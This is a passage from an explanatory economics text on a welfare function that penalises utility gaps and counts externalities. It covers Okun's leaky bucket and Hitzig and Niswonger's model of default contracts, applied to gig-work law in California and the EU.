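The gap now carries two penalties, which is correct if β represents fairness between the parties and γk represents crime. But if the planner chose β = 0.05 because of crime, and γk is also 0.05, the same harm is counted twice. At a gap of 4, the penalty is then 1.6 when it should be 0.8. To avoid this, the planner can set β as if the gap affected no one else, and include all the side effects in u_r.

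The same problem arises when economists infer a government's values from its policies. Støstad and Cowell find that the American tax system of 2019 could reflect either a greater concern for people on low incomes or a realistic concern about inequality's side effects, but does not redistribute enough to reflect both. Anyone who attributes the whole policy to fairness and then adds a separate term for crime is using the same evidence twice.

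The size of the side effects is much less certain. *The power of treating inequality as an externality*, a short column by Støstad on this research, gives a median estimate which implies that the average American would give up 13% of their income for Denmark's level of inequality. Under that estimate, the best top rate of income tax in the model rises from 63% to 81%. But the estimate comes from people's answers about hypothetical societies. Direct evidence is hard to get because other things usually change along with a country's inequality, and Støstad doubts that anyone can convincingly measure the effects. They could even be positive, for example if high incomes encourage innovation. In that case k is negative, and the total penalty on the gap is smaller than β alone.

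### Asking people about externalities

A planner can sometimes observe an external effect directly, as when the government knows what it spends on uninsured care. At other times, the planner has to ask people how much something affects them, and they may exaggerate. Daske (2018), in *Externality Assessments, Welfare Judgments, and Mechanism Design*, studies what a planner can achieve when only the people affected know how large the effect is.

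In the model, two people each have a private payoff and also care about the other's payoff, with a weight between −1 and 1. The weight might be negative because of spite in a divorce, or positive because a town benefits from its neighbor's public services. Each person knows their own payoff and weight, which are statistically independent of the other person's. The planner asks each person for their payoff and weight, chooses an outcome, and sets payments that give them a reason to answer honestly.

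Daske proves that the planner has to maximize the sum of the private payoffs and ignore the externalities if the payments must sum to zero and the rule must work however payoffs and weights are distributed. The theorem covers rules that respond to people's payoffs, treat the two people broadly symmetrically, and never choose an outcome that both could improve on.

A spiteful person enjoys seeing the other person pay, so a payment meant to reward honesty can encourage lying. The only kind of scheme that works pays each person what the other can expect to gain from the decision, given the first person's report. Because one person's receipt is the other's payment, the weights cancel out, and both people do best by reporting the payoffs that make the sum largest.

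The limit disappears, and nearly any rule becomes possible, if the planner can add or remove money or if everyone already knows how much each person cares about the other's payoff. Daske and March (2024), in *Efficient incentives with social preferences*, also show that groups of three or more can reach an efficient outcome with payments that sum to zero, but this doesn't mean they can carry out any weighting of externalities a planner prefers.

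The theorem does not rule out the externality term, because the outsiders in W are not among the two people in Daske's model. The theorem matters most when the parties are the only source of information about the effects in question. Daske adds that the result also counts against welfare measures that penalize inequality, since they too depart from the plain sum of payoffs. A planner who wants to use them under these conditions must be prepared to spend money or waste it.

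## How the weights change the optimum

The effect of the equity weight β depends on how the two parties can transfer utility. If one can pay the other without loss, the planner makes the same choice at every β above zero. If part of each payment is lost, β determines how much to transfer. If the parties can't pay each other, β changes the other terms of their deal.

### Free transfers

In the health benefits example, the firm's utility is R − q² − c and the worker's is c − (q − θ)². Here c is pay, q is the level of benefits, and outsiders gain q. With R = 2, θ = 0.8 and γ = 0.4, a planner who ignores the utility gap chooses q = 0.5 (derived in the previous section), which gives a total surplus of 1.66.

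A planner with a positive β chooses the same q. Pay affects only the gap, so the planner can choose q to maximize S + γq and then use pay to close the gap. Each party should get half of 1.66, which requires c = 0.92:

Firm: 2 − 0.25 − 0.92 = 0.83

Worker: 0.92 − 0.09 = 0.83

This is the first-best outcome, the one a planner would choose with full information and free use of transfers. W is 1.86, and every other contract has a utility gap, a smaller S + γq, or both.

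The worker's pay is c = R/2 − γθ/4, so it falls as γ, the planner's weight on outsiders, rises. At γ = 0, benefits are 0.4, pay is 1 and each party gets 0.84. At γ = 0.4, helping outsiders leaves each party with 0.01 less.

The equity weight β does not appear in either formula. At β = 0, every level of pay is optimal because the planner doesn't mind who gets the surplus, but as soon as β rises above zero, only one contract is optimal. Hitzig and Niswonger concede that this "may appear extreme", since a planner with the slightest concern for equality would insist on a perfectly equal split.

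The jump in the optimum has little effect on W when β is small. Suppose the firm pays 0.42 instead of 0.92, which opens a gap of 1 and lowers W by β. Planners with β = 0.001 and β = 1 both prefer the equal split, but the first would hardly object to the unequal one. With free transfers, β determines how much a departure from equality lowers W, but not where the optimum lies.

The form of the penalty doesn't matter much either. Because utility is quasilinear, each unit of utility that one party gives up at q = 0.5 goes to the other, so the possible splits lie on a straight line. The optimum is the midpoint of that line under the squared gap, the absolute gap and the worst-off rule. Planners who disagree about β or the shape of the penalty can therefore agree on the contract, as long as they all want an equal split.

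Payments also help reconcile fairness with welfare when people share out things that can't be split. *Two Birds With One Stone* (Narayan, Suzuki and Vetta, 2021) uses envy-freeness as its standard of fairness, meaning that nobody would rather have someone else's share. Suppose a painting is worth $10 to one heir and $8 to another. Without a payment, whoever doesn't get the painting envies the other. But if the first heir takes it and pays the second $5, neither would gain by swapping shares.

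Narayan and colleagues measure welfare mainly by the geometric mean of people's utilities. In some cases, if nobody pays anything, every division that payments could make envy-free achieves only a tiny fraction of the highest possible welfare. With payments, there is always an envy-free division that achieves at least 69% of it. If welfare is instead the plain sum of utilities, guaranteeing n people more than 1/n of the largest possible sum can require an amount of money that grows in proportion to the number of items. Fairness can therefore require one party to have a lot of cash, even when it would reduce welfare only a little.

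### Okun's leaky bucket

A government that moves income between households usually loses some of it. The economist Arthur Okun made this loss the subject of his 1975 book *Equality and Efficiency: The Big Tradeoff*. Brookings' *40 years after Arthur Okun's "Tradeoff," the classic book still has lessons* quotes its central claim: "We can't have our cake of market efficiency and share it equally." The firm and the worker in the example above can be efficient and share the surplus equally, because no money is lost in the payments between them.

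Okun's best-known illustration is a leaky bucket. As Reed College's *Case of the Day* (2016) recounts, Okun compared the richest 5% of American families, whose after-tax income averaged $45,000 in 1974, with the poorest 20%, who averaged $5,000. A tax of $4,000 on each rich family could pay for a grant of $1,000 to each poor family, since there were four times as many poor families. But the government has to carry the money in a bucket that leaks. Each poor family gets $900 if 10% leaks out, and $10 if 99% does. Okun asked readers how large a leak they would accept. His own answer was up to 60%, according to The Incidental Economist's *Okun’s leaky-bucket experiment*.

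Okun's leaks include the cost of administering taxes and benefits, and weaker incentives to work, save and invest. Rich people may work less because they keep less of what they earn, and poor people may work less because they can lose benefits if they earn more.

Suppose that party 1 gives up t units and a fraction k of them reaches party 2. Total surplus falls by (1 − k)t and the gap narrows by (1 + k)t, so

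W = S − (1 − k)t − β[D − (1 + k)t]²

where S and D are the surplus and the gap before the transfer. A little more t lowers total surplus at the rate 1 − k. It reduces the penalty at the rate 2β(1 + k) times the remaining gap. The planner stops when the two rates are equal, which leaves a gap of

(1 − k)/(2β(1 + k))

If the gap is already smaller than this, the planner transfers nothing. Okun stated the same principle in a passage quoted in The Incidental Economist's *Equality vs. efficiency*: promote equality until the added benefit just matches the added cost.

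The table applies the formula to the outcome (10, 2) when half of each unit arrives.

| β | Taken from party 1 | Final utilities | Remaining gap | Total surplus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 0 | (10, 2) | 8 | 12 |
| 0.05 | 3.11 | (6.89, 3.56) | 3.33 | 10.44 |
| 0.1 | 4.22 | (5.78, 4.11) | 1.67 | 9.89 |
| 0.5 | 5.11 | (4.89, 4.56) | 0.33 | 9.44 |

No transfer is worthwhile below β = 1/48, or about 0.021. Above that, a higher β always leads to a larger transfer, but the parties never become quite equal. Closing the gap by one unit always reduces surplus by a third of a unit, while the benefit of closing it further shrinks as the gap narrows. The optimum changes continuously with the equity weight, whereas with free transfers any positive β closes the gap completely.

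The k in the formula is the fraction that arrives from the last unit transferred, which may be lower than the average. Higher tax rates may discourage more work, so k can start high and fall as the transfer grows. If half of the last unit is lost, a planner with β = 0.05 stops at a gap of 3.33, even if little was lost from earlier units. Fixed costs affect whether the planner should make the transfer at all. At β = 0.05, the transfer in the table raises W from 8.8 to 9.89. If setting up the program costs the two parties more than 1.09 in total, and they share that cost equally, the planner should leave them at (10, 2).

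When more of each transfer is lost, more inequality remains because the recipient gets less of what is taken and because a planner may choose to take less. *Growth versus equity in a stochastic multiplicative wealth model* (2026) isolates the first effect by holding the tax rate constant in a model where people's wealth grows and shrinks at random. In that model, the larger the share of tax revenue that administration consumes, the more unequal wealth is in the long run. The second effect appears when a planner starts from (10, 2) with β = 0.05. The planner takes 3.11 units if half arrives, but only 1.11 if a fifth does.

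Okun thought the marginal rule was hard to apply because nobody can say exactly how much a program would add to equality or subtract from efficiency. Economists have since estimated the size of the leak. *Measuring Economic Efficiency Using Inverse-Optimum Weights* (Hendren 2020) finds that the United States could turn $1 of surplus for the poor into roughly $1.50 to $2 for the rich by making its taxes less progressive. If transfers from rich to poor work on similar terms, k is between about 0.5 and 0.67. A planner with β = 0.05 would then stop at a gap between 2 and 3.33.

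Hendren's estimate also means that a planner who starts from equality may want to create a gap. Suppose the parties are at (6, 6) and party 1 gains 2 units for each unit that party 2 gives up. With β = 0.05, W is highest at about (8.22, 4.89), where the gap is again 3.33. Total surplus rises by 1.11, from 12 to 13.11, which outweighs the penalty of 0.56. The planner therefore aims for the same gap whether the parties start far apart or equal, if the rate of exchange is the same in both directions.

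### How much leakage to accept

Under W, the acceptable leak depends on the absolute gap. Suppose a planner treats Okun's incomes as utilities and answers his question by accepting a leak of at most 60% between families who are $40,000 apart. This answer determines β, and therefore the limit at every other gap. The limit is about 35% at a gap of $20,000 and about 92% at $80,000.

Economists more often use welfare functions in which the ratio of incomes matters. *Protected Income and Inequality Aversion* (Fleurbaey and Zambrano, 2024) explains how to interpret the coefficient of inequality aversion in such a function. With a coefficient of 3, a planner would take up to $8 from someone to give $1 to a person with half that income, accepting a loss of 87.5% of the money. The limit is the same whether the two people have $20,000 and $10,000 or $200,000 and $100,000. Under W, the planner would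 tolerate a much larger loss for the second pair because their gap is ten times as large.

Because these limits apply to very small transfers, they can make a planner's views sound more extreme than they are. A coefficient of 2 permits a loss of up to 75% of a dollar taken from someone twice as rich as the recipient. But Fleurbaey and Zambrano point out that a milder-sounding principle also requires a coefficient of at least 2. The principle approves of a transfer if the donor loses the same percentage of income that the recipient gains, and the donor doesn't end up poorer than the recipient. If the donor is twice as rich, such a transfer loses only half of the money.

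Similarly, under W the acceptable loss shrinks as the gap narrows. At β = 0.05, the limit is 89% at a gap of 8 and 50% at a gap of 3.33. Someone who finds 89% shocking may have no objection to 50%, although both limits come from the same weight.

Fleurbaey and Zambrano propose another way to measure someone's dislike of inequality. Starting from equal incomes, they ask for the most one person could be required to give up so that another can gain, however large the gain. The limit is about 30% of the first person's income with a coefficient of 3, and all of it with a coefficient of 1 or less. Under W, the most a planner would take is 1/(8β), whatever the starting level. At β = 0.05 this is 2.5 units, and the other person has to gain 7.5 to justify it. A larger gain would not justify a larger sacrifice, because the extra penalty would exceed the extra surplus.

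### No transfers

Sometimes the parties can't move money between them at all. A law or a collective agreement might fix the worker's pay, so that the planner can choose only the level of benefits. Both total surplus and the gap then depend on q:

W(q) = S(q) − βD(q)² + γu_r(q)

At the best q, a small change in benefits leaves W the same. Writing a prime for the rate of change as q rises, this means that

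S′(q) + γu_r′(q) = 2βD(q)D′(q)

The left side is what a little more q adds to surplus and to the externality term, and the right side is what it adds to the penalty. If more q narrows the gap, the right side is negative. The planner then raises q past the point where S + γu_r is highest and gives up some of that total for a smaller gap.

Suppose that pay is fixed at 0.6, with R = 2 and θ = 0.8 as before, and set γ = 0 to begin with. The firm's utility is 1.4 − q² and the worker's is 0.6 − (q − 0.8)², so the gap is D = 1.44 − 1.6q. Since S′(q) = 1.6 − 4q and D′(q) = −1.6, the condition becomes

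1.6 − 4q = −3.2β(1.44 − 1.6q)

Solving for q gives

q = (1.6 + 4.608β)/(4 + 5.12β)

| β | Benefits, q | Firm | Worker | Gap | Total surplus |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.40 | 1.24 | 0.44 | 0.80 | 1.68 |
| 1 | 0.68 | 0.94 | 0.59 | 0.35 | 1.52 |
| 3.125 | 0.80 | 0.76 | 0.60 | 0.16 | 1.36 |

As β rises from 0 to 3.125, the firm loses 0.48 and the worker gains 0.16. Benefits work as a leaky bucket that leaks more as q rises. At q = 0.4, a small increase helps the worker as much as it costs the firm, so nothing leaks. At q = 0.6, only a third of the firm's cost reaches the worker. At q = 0.8, the worker already has the preferred level of benefits and gains nothing from a further increase. The fraction that reaches the worker is (0.8 − q)/q, and substituting this for k in the leaky-bucket formula gives the same gaps as in the table.

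Because the leak starts at zero, even a small β raises the optimal benefits a little, whereas the planner in Okun's case acts only if β is above 1/48. Above β = 3.125, the benefits that maximize W are so high that they hurt the worker as well as the firm, which illustrates the main objection to the penalty.

The effect of β also depends on the level at which pay is fixed, because that level determines how unequal the parties are under the efficient contract. When pay is 1, the efficient contract, q = 0.4, already gives the parties equal utility, so β has no effect. A planner with β = 1 raises benefits to 0.47 when pay is 0.9 and to 0.68 when pay is 0.6.

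*Redesigning Service Level Agreements* (2024) describes a similar pattern in city inspections, where a government has to decide how quickly to respond to problems in different boroughs. It defines the "price of equity" as the extra efficiency loss under the most equitable policy, as a proportion of the loss under the most efficient one. The trade-off between efficiency and equity is small in absolute terms if the city has enough inspectors to reach every borough within a reasonable time, and there is no trade-off if the boroughs are alike. It becomes large when inspectors are scarce, or when leaving problems uninspected does more harm in some boroughs than in others.

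### When the two weights conflict

With free transfers, β and γ don't interact, because γ determines benefits and pay then divides the surplus equally. When pay is fixed, the planner has to use benefits for both purposes. With pay at 0.6 and γ = 0.4, the optimum is

q = (2 + 4.608β)/(4 + 5.12β)

Both weights now raise benefits. Setting γ = 0.4 alone raises q from 0.4 to 0.5, and setting β = 1 alone raises it to 0.68. Setting both raises q to 0.72, a smaller increase than the two separate increases combined. This optimum is a weighted average of 0.5, the best level for surplus and outsiders together, and 0.9, the level that would close the gap. A higher β shifts the average toward 0.9, so changing γ has less effect.

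Hitzig and Niswonger find a similar overlap in their model of regulation, where a minimum level of benefits can both help outsiders and reduce inequality. A higher minimum could therefore reflect concern for taxpayers, workers or both.

Both weights raise q in this example because the worker has less utility than the firm and benefits help outsiders. If either fact changes, the weights move q in opposite directions. Suppose pay is fixed at 1.2, so that at q = 0.4 the worker has 1.04 and the firm has 0.64. More benefits would widen the gap, so β lowers q while γ still raises it. With γ = 0.4 and β = 0.3125, the two effects cancel out and the planner leaves q at 0.4.

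The same can happen if pay is 0.6 but each unit of benefits harms outsiders by one unit, perhaps because generous coverage leads to longer waits for other patients. With γ = 0.4, the planner would lower q to 0.3 if β were zero, but at β = 0.156 the planner again leaves q at 0.4. In both cases the planner chooses what the parties would choose on their own, despite caring about inequality and outsiders.

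Road tolls are an example of such a conflict. Each driver slows others down, and a toll makes drivers take that delay into account, but it can be a heavy burden for people on low incomes. *When Efficiency meets Equity in Congestion Pricing and Revenue Refunding Schemes* (2021) finds that if the authority returns the revenue to travelers through well-designed refunds, tolls can reduce the total cost of travel without making wealth more unequal than it would be with no tolls. Because the refunds are transfers, the authority can use tolls to correct the externality and refunds to address inequality.

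Transfers can have external effects if outsiders receive some of what is lost in the transfer. Suppose they receive all of it, for example as fees that exceed the cost of the service. For γ between 0 and 1, the remaining gap is then (1 − γ)(1 − k)/(2β(1 + k)). With k = 0.5 and β = 0.05, it falls from 3.33 at γ = 0 to 2 at γ = 0.4. At γ = 1 it is zero, because a unit outsiders gain then counts as much as a unit the parties lose.

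| | Free transfers | Costly transfers | No transfers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Condition for the optimum | S′ + γu_r′ = 0 and D = 0 | D = (1 − k)/(2β(1 + k)), unless the gap is already smaller | S′ + γu_r′ = 2βDD′ |
| Effect of raising β from a positive level | None | A larger transfer once β is high enough | Benefits move toward the level that closes the gap |
| Effect of γ | Changes benefits, and pay adjusts to keep the split equal | None, unless outsiders receive part of the leak | Benefits move in the direction that helps outsiders |
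| Surplus given up for equality | None | The amount that leaks | The amount lost by moving benefits |
| Example | q = 0.5, c = 0.92, and each party gets 0.83 | From (10, 2) to (6.89, 3.56) at k = 0.5 and β = 0.05 | q rises from 0.40 to 0.68 at pay 0.6, γ = 0 and β = 1 |

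## Using the function to regulate contracts between workers and firms

Hitzig and Niswonger ask how close a regulator with limited information and power can get to the first-best contract and its equal split. A legislature that writes rules for millions of jobs doesn't know how much health coverage each worker wants (θ). The worker and the firm know θ, but a court couldn't verify it, so the law can't make a contract's terms depend on it.

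The regulator in the model can't dictate pay. Exact payments are costly to enforce when people can settle in cash, and the law would have to specify the required pay for every level of coverage. The regulator also can't tax or subsidize the parties.

The regulator can set a default contract, which specifies the benefits and pay that apply if the parties' talks fail. It can also limit the levels of benefits that courts will enforce, for example by setting a minimum. Hitzig and Niswonger call this combination "default delegation", because the parties make the final choice.

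Other areas of law already work this way. If an American sales contract doesn't mention a delivery date, the default is a "reasonable time". The parties can set their own date, but courts won't enforce one that is "manifestly unreasonable". Couples can sign a premarital contract that replaces the default division of their assets, but courts ignore any terms about custody, which affect children who never agreed to them.

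### How the parties bargain

The firm's utility is R − q² − c and the worker's is c − (q − θ)², as before. The parties know θ, the default and the limits when they negotiate. Hitzig and Niswonger assume Nash bargaining, named after the mathematician John Nash, in which the parties choose the contract that maximizes

(worker's gain over the default)^δ × (firm's gain over the default)^(1 − δ)

The exponent δ, between 0 and 1, is the worker's bargaining power. It reflects factors like unions and the number of employers competing for workers. Because the parties can adjust pay freely, they choose the permitted level of benefits that maximizes their total surplus. They then set pay so that the worker gets a share δ of the gain over the default and the firm gets the rest.

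Suppose R = 2, θ = 0.2, default benefits are 0.5 and default pay is 0.92. If the talks fail, each party gets 0.83. This worker wants little coverage, so the parties cut benefits to θ/2 = 0.1, which raises total surplus from 1.66 to 1.98. With equal power, each takes half of the extra 0.32 and ends up with 0.99. At δ = 1/4, the worker gains 0.08 and the firm gains 0.24. At δ = 0, the firm makes a take-it-or-leave-it offer and keeps the whole gain.

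### Two kinds of worker

Now suppose some workers have θ = 0.2 and others have θ = 0.8, power is equal, and there is no externality. The same default contract gives each party 0.83 with either kind of worker. A worker with θ = 0.8 and the firm agree on benefits of 0.4 and get 0.84 each. The regulator gets an efficient contract and an equal split for both kinds of worker without knowing each worker's θ.

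This works because the regulator has two gaps to close and can adjust two parts of the default, pay and benefits. Raising default pay changes both gaps by the same amount, while raising default benefits changes them by different amounts because the two workers value coverage differently.

Hitzig and Niswonger prove that with two states (here, two values of θ) and no externality, a single default can achieve any first-best outcome that a more elaborate scheme could. Such a scheme might ask both parties to report θ and threaten them with different contracts if their reports conflict. The result assumes that the parties can always renegotiate.

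For a default to work, the parties' preferences must depend on θ in a way that affects pay. In the health example, this requires only that δ is below 1. If the worker had all the power (δ = 1), the firm would always end up with its default profit, which is the same for both workers, so it could not get 0.99 with one and 0.84 with the other. A high δ below 1 still requires an extreme default. At δ = 0.9, default benefits would have to be 1.5, almost twice what the keener worker wants.

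An externality also calls for limits on contracts, since the parties would bargain away from any default. At γ = 0.4, the first-best levels of benefits are 0.2 and 0.5, and the regulator can achieve them by enforcing only contracts that set one of these two levels. The parties then choose the one closer to their preferred level, θ/2. Workers with θ = 0.2 and their firms prefer 0.1, so they choose 0.2. The other workers and their firms prefer 0.4, so they choose 0.5.

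This fails if the externality is too large relative to the difference between the workers. At γ = 0.8, the permitted levels would be 0.3 and 0.6, and both kinds of worker would end up with 0.3. In this example, γ has to be below 0.6, the difference between the two values of θ.

If both conditions hold, the regulator can use the default and the limits to achieve the first-best for two kinds of worker, even when it cares about both equity and externalities. But the two tools may no longer be independent, because limits reduce what the parties can gain by bargaining. If one party takes most of that gain, the limits also change the utility gap, and the regulator has to adjust the default.

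Neither tool fully works if there is a third kind of worker, with θ = 0.5. Under the default above, these workers end up 0.09 ahead of the firm, and no other default would close all three gaps. The list of permitted benefits would be 0.2, 0.35 and 0.5, and workers with θ = 0.5 or 0.8 would settle on the level meant for the group with the next lower θ. A scheme based on reports can sometimes do better, but Hitzig and Niswonger note that it may need complex enforcement and a lot of communication with the regulator.

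### Many kinds of worker

In their main application, Hitzig and Niswonger assume that θ is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1. The regulator maximizes the average of W over all workers, and the penalty applies to the utility gap between each worker and firm after they bargain.

When the worker and the firm have equal bargaining power, bargaining adds the same amount to both utilities, so the final gap equals the gap under the default contract. The best default sets benefits at 1/2, the average amount workers want, and pay at R/2 − 1/12, where R is revenue. Pay is slightly below half of revenue because the firm also pays for the benefits. If default benefits were zero, workers who wanted a lot of coverage would have a much worse fallback than other workers, and the average squared gap would be 16 times as large even with the best pay for that default.

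With firm control (δ = 0), the best default has benefits of 3/8 and pay of R/2 + 1/64. The table compares these cases with worker control (δ = 1) for γ = 0 and β between 0 and 2. A negative lead means the worker is ahead.

| | Equal power | Firm control | Worker control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default benefits | 1/2 | 3/8 | Any level, q_d |
| Default pay | R/2 − 1/12 | R/2 + 1/64 | R/2 + 1/12 − q_d² |
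| Firm's lead at θ = 0 | 1/6 | 1/4 | −1/6 |
| Firm's lead at θ = 1/2 | −1/12 | −1/8 | −1/24 |
| Firm's lead at θ = 1 | 1/6 | 1/4 | 1/3 |
| Average squared gap | 1/180 | 1/80 | 1/45 |

The average gap is zero in every column, so the columns differ in how much the gap varies between workers. W is lowest when workers have all the power, even though it penalizes inequality. This happens because only the worker's preferences depend on θ. If the firm has all the power, each worker gets the value of the default, which varies with θ, and the regulator can use that variation to keep the gaps small. If the worker has all the power, the firm's profit is the same for every θ, so the worker's utility varies as much as the surplus does.

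Under firm control, the best default stays the same and no limits on benefits bind until β reaches 2. Above 2, the permitted range of benefits shrinks from both ends. The worker always ends up with the value of the default, so a limit that makes bargaining less profitable hurts only the firm. When the firm is ahead by D, an extra unit of its profit adds 1 − 2βD to W. At the largest gap, D = 1/4, this reaches zero when β = 2. A planner with a higher β would lower the firm's profit at the extremes even though the worker gained nothing.

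As β rises further, the minimum, the maximum and the default converge, until the regulator in effect mandates a single level of benefits. Hitzig and Niswonger expect β to be below the threshold in most cases of interest, but they don't estimate it. The threshold of 2, like any value of β, depends on the model's unit of utility.

### Where the minimum comes from

With an externality and equal power, the best minimum is γ/2. Without limits, each contract sets a level of θ/2, which is γ/4 below the first-best level of θ/2 + γ/4. A minimum m changes the contract only for workers with θ below 2m, since the others already choose more.

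When a worker's level differs from their first-best level, W falls by twice the square of the difference. The best single level for a group is therefore the average of its members' first-best levels. For workers between θ = 0 and θ = 2m, this average is m/2 + γ/4. Setting it equal to m gives m = γ/2.

At γ = 0.4 the minimum is 0.2, and it binds for the 40% of workers with θ below 0.4. The first-best levels for these workers range from 0.1 to 0.3, so some get more than their first-best level and others get less. The remaining 60% still get 0.1 less than theirs. The minimum is therefore an imprecise substitute for a subsidy, and it reduces the average loss from the externality only from 0.02 to about 0.015.

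The best minimum also depends on how many workers want coverage. In Hitzig and Niswonger's second distribution, higher values of θ are more common, and the minimum rises to 3γ/4 because fewer contracts are with workers who want little coverage. Default benefits rise from 1/2 to 3/5, and default pay falls to R/2 − 3/20 to compensate the firm.

### Benefits or cash

Hitzig and Niswonger conclude from these results that a regulator who becomes more concerned about equity or outsiders should require more benefits, whereas one who sees workers lose bargaining power should improve their fallback in cash.

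The regulator shifts the default from benefits toward cash when the firm controls bargaining. The gains from bargaining don't affect the gap when power is equal, but a firm with control keeps them all, so the regulator wants a default that leaves less to bargain over. The parties settle on benefits of 1/4 on average, so moving default benefits from 1/2 to 3/8 brings them closer to the settlement and cuts the average gain from bargaining from 1/6 to 7/96. Workers also need more cash to keep up with the firm, so default pay rises by about 0.1. Halfway between the two cases, at δ = 1/4, default benefits are 5/12 and default pay is R/2 − 5/288.

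An extra unit of default pay moves every gap by 2 in the worker's favor, so the regulator sets default pay to bring the average gap to zero. This is the best choice at any positive β, so a higher β is not a reason to raise default pay. A higher β makes the regulator willing to give up more surplus to reduce the remaining gaps, which it can do by limiting benefits.

Under firm control, the firm's utility exceeds the worker's by the most when θ is near 0 or 1. A minimum binds for workers with θ near 0 and reduces the firm's profit from them. If γ is positive, the regulator already sets a minimum, and concern for the utility gap is a further reason to raise it. Solving the model at γ = 0.2 gives a minimum of 0.10 when β is close to zero and about 0.134 when β = 1. Default benefits rise only from 0.377 to 0.379, and default pay falls by 0.0015.

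The conclusion about benefits applies in fewer cases than its wording suggests. When the worker and the firm have equal bargaining power, β affects neither the default nor the limits. The same is true for an unequal target if the worker's bargaining power matches the share the regulator wants the worker to have. When the firm has control and there is no externality, β has no effect until it reaches 2.

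A higher minimum also doesn't make the average worker better off in this model. Default pay already gives workers and firms the same average utility, so each side gets half of the average surplus, and a binding minimum makes that surplus smaller. Benefits go up, but this helps outsiders and makes the gaps more even. A minimum could help workers more in practice if the regulator can't set the default it wants. Hitzig and Niswonger acknowledge that regulators may have little direct control over workers' fallbacks, and that a higher legal minimum tends to improve those fallbacks.

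### What the model assumes

The division of labor between defaults and limits is a result that Hitzig and Niswonger prove under stated conditions. The exact numbers also depend on the quadratic utilities, the distribution of θ and an externality that grows in proportion to benefits. Several other features are assumptions that the model cannot test:

- The regulator wants to maximize W and knows R.
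- Bargaining costs nothing and always reaches an efficient contract within the limits.
- Bargaining power is fixed, so a new law doesn't change it.
- Every worker and firm make a contract, so regulation doesn't affect the number of jobs.
- The permitted benefits form one unbroken range. Hitzig and Niswonger show that this is best with equal power, but with firm control they argue for it mainly when β is small.

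The default is the hardest part of the model to match to a real job. In the model, if talks fail, the firm must still employ the worker on the default terms. A real firm can usually hire someone else or leave the job unfilled, and the worker falls back on another employer or on unemployment benefits. Default pay in the model raises the worker's fallback and lowers the firm's by the same amount. Unemployment benefits also raise the worker's fallback, but the firm does not owe them as pay.

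In the May 2022 version of the paper, Hitzig and Niswonger treat a minimum wage as equivalent to default pay. This is also an approximation, because a legal minimum wage applies to the final contract, while parties in the model can agree on less than the default. For example, with firm control, R = 2 and θ = 0.8, default pay is 1.016, but the parties settle on pay of 0.995 with slightly more coverage, which a minimum wage of 1.016 would prevent.

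### Gig work in California

Hitzig and Niswonger apply the model to platform work, such as driving for Uber or delivering food through an app. Employees are entitled to benefits and a minimum wage that independent contractors usually lack, so governments have disputed whether platform workers are employees or contractors.

California's Assembly Bill 5 (AB5), passed in 2019, made it harder to classify workers as contractors. According to JD Supra, the hiring company has to prove all three parts of an "ABC" test, including that the worker is free from its control. In the model's terms, employee status limits the contracts that courts will enforce. It also improves the worker's fallback, because other companies have to offer the same minimum terms.

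AB5's stated reasons fit both weights in W. The law describes misclassified workers as exploited, an equity concern, and mentions the state's lost tax and social insurance revenue, an externality. Hitzig and Niswonger argue that if these were the main reasons for the law, its minimum benefits were the most important part to keep. If the main reason was a decline in bargaining power, minimum wages and unemployment insurance mattered more.

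In November 2020, California voters passed Proposition 22, after Uber and Lyft spent more than $200 million on the campaign. The measure exempts app-based drivers from the ABC test and treats them as contractors if their companies meet certain conditions (Foley & Lardner, *California Supreme Court Upholds App-Based Driver Worker Classification Statute*). Drivers get some minimum earnings and health coverage, but not all the benefits that employees receive.

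Supporters said that drivers would rather have higher pay than more benefits. In the model, this claim means that most drivers have a low θ, which would justify a lower minimum. The best policy also depends on how large the externality is and how much power drivers have, which the claim doesn't address.

Proposition 22 survived its main court challenge on July 25, 2024, when California's supreme court unanimously upheld the contractor classification. At the Lectern's *Supreme Court rejects a challenge to Prop. 22, defers judgment on another* (2024) notes that the court left a second legal question open. AB5 still governs many other kinds of work. In 2025 the state enacted Assembly Bill 1340, which lets ride-hailing drivers bargain collectively while remaining contractors.

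Collective bargaining would raise δ. Hitzig and Niswonger chose firm control as the closest match to American gig work partly because collective bargaining law did not protect contractors. If drivers do gain power, the best defaults in the model have somewhat higher benefits and lower pay than under firm control.

### The EU Platform Work Directive

Unlike Proposition 22, the European Union's Platform Work Directive, *Directive (EU) 2024/2831 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), requires the law to presume that a person is an employee if the facts indicate that a platform directs and controls their work. To rebut the presumption, the platform must prove that the person is not an employee.

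Member states had until December 2, 2026 to write the directive into national law. Only Estonia, Italy, Lithuania and Slovakia met the deadline, according to *Csak négy ország tett eleget határidőre az ételfutárok, taxisok és csomagszállítók védelmét* (Haász, 2026). A few others already had laws that covered parts of the directive. The day before the deadline, *EU Delays on Gig Worker Rights Leave Millions Without Protection* (Simet and Bacciarelli, 2026) reported that eight countries, including Germany and Denmark, had not even published a draft. The EU's Court of Justice can fine countries that are late. For contracts already running on December 2, the presumption covers only the period from that date.

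The presumption resembles a default because it holds unless something displaces it. The parties in the model can replace the default by agreement, but under the directive the platform needs evidence to displace the presumption. The directive requires authorities to look at how the work is actually done, whatever the contract calls it. Employee status is therefore closer to a limit on contracts for a worker whom the platform actually controls. It can also improve the worker's fallback if other platforms have to follow the same rule.

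The directive does less to address externalities. The European Union notes in the preamble that misclassification affects countries' tax bases and social protection systems, and Simet and Bacciarelli cite a European Commission estimate of up to €4 billion a year in lost taxes and contributions. Yet the presumption of employment doesn't apply to tax or social security proceedings unless a country chooses to extend it. A platform worker can use it to claim an employee's rights from the company, but the authority collecting the missing contributions may have to prove employment without it.

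## The objection that the penalty can favor making people worse off

W can rise when a change hurts someone and helps no one, though most people would call such a change bad. A loss to the better-off party lowers total surplus but also narrows the utility gap, and if the gap is wide enough, the penalty falls by more than surplus does.

### Where the limit lies

A small gain for the better-off party changes W at the rate 1 − 2βD. A small loss that affects nobody else therefore raises W whenever

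D > 1/(2β)

At β = 0.1, the limit is a gap of 5. The outcome (10, 2) has a gap of 8 and scores 12 − 6.4 = 5.6. If party 1 loses 3 units, the outcome becomes (7, 2), which has a gap of 5 and scores 9 − 2.5 = 6.5. The planner prefers (7, 2), although party 2 gains nothing from the change.

The same planner would not want party 1 to lose everything above 2, since (2, 2) scores only 4. Lowering the better-off party to the other's level raises W only when the gap is wider than 1/β, which is 10 here. But the planner would accept some harm to both parties, since (7, 1.9) scores 6.3, which is still more than 5.6. W can therefore violate even the weak Pareto principle, which requires one outcome to rank above another if everyone is better off in it.

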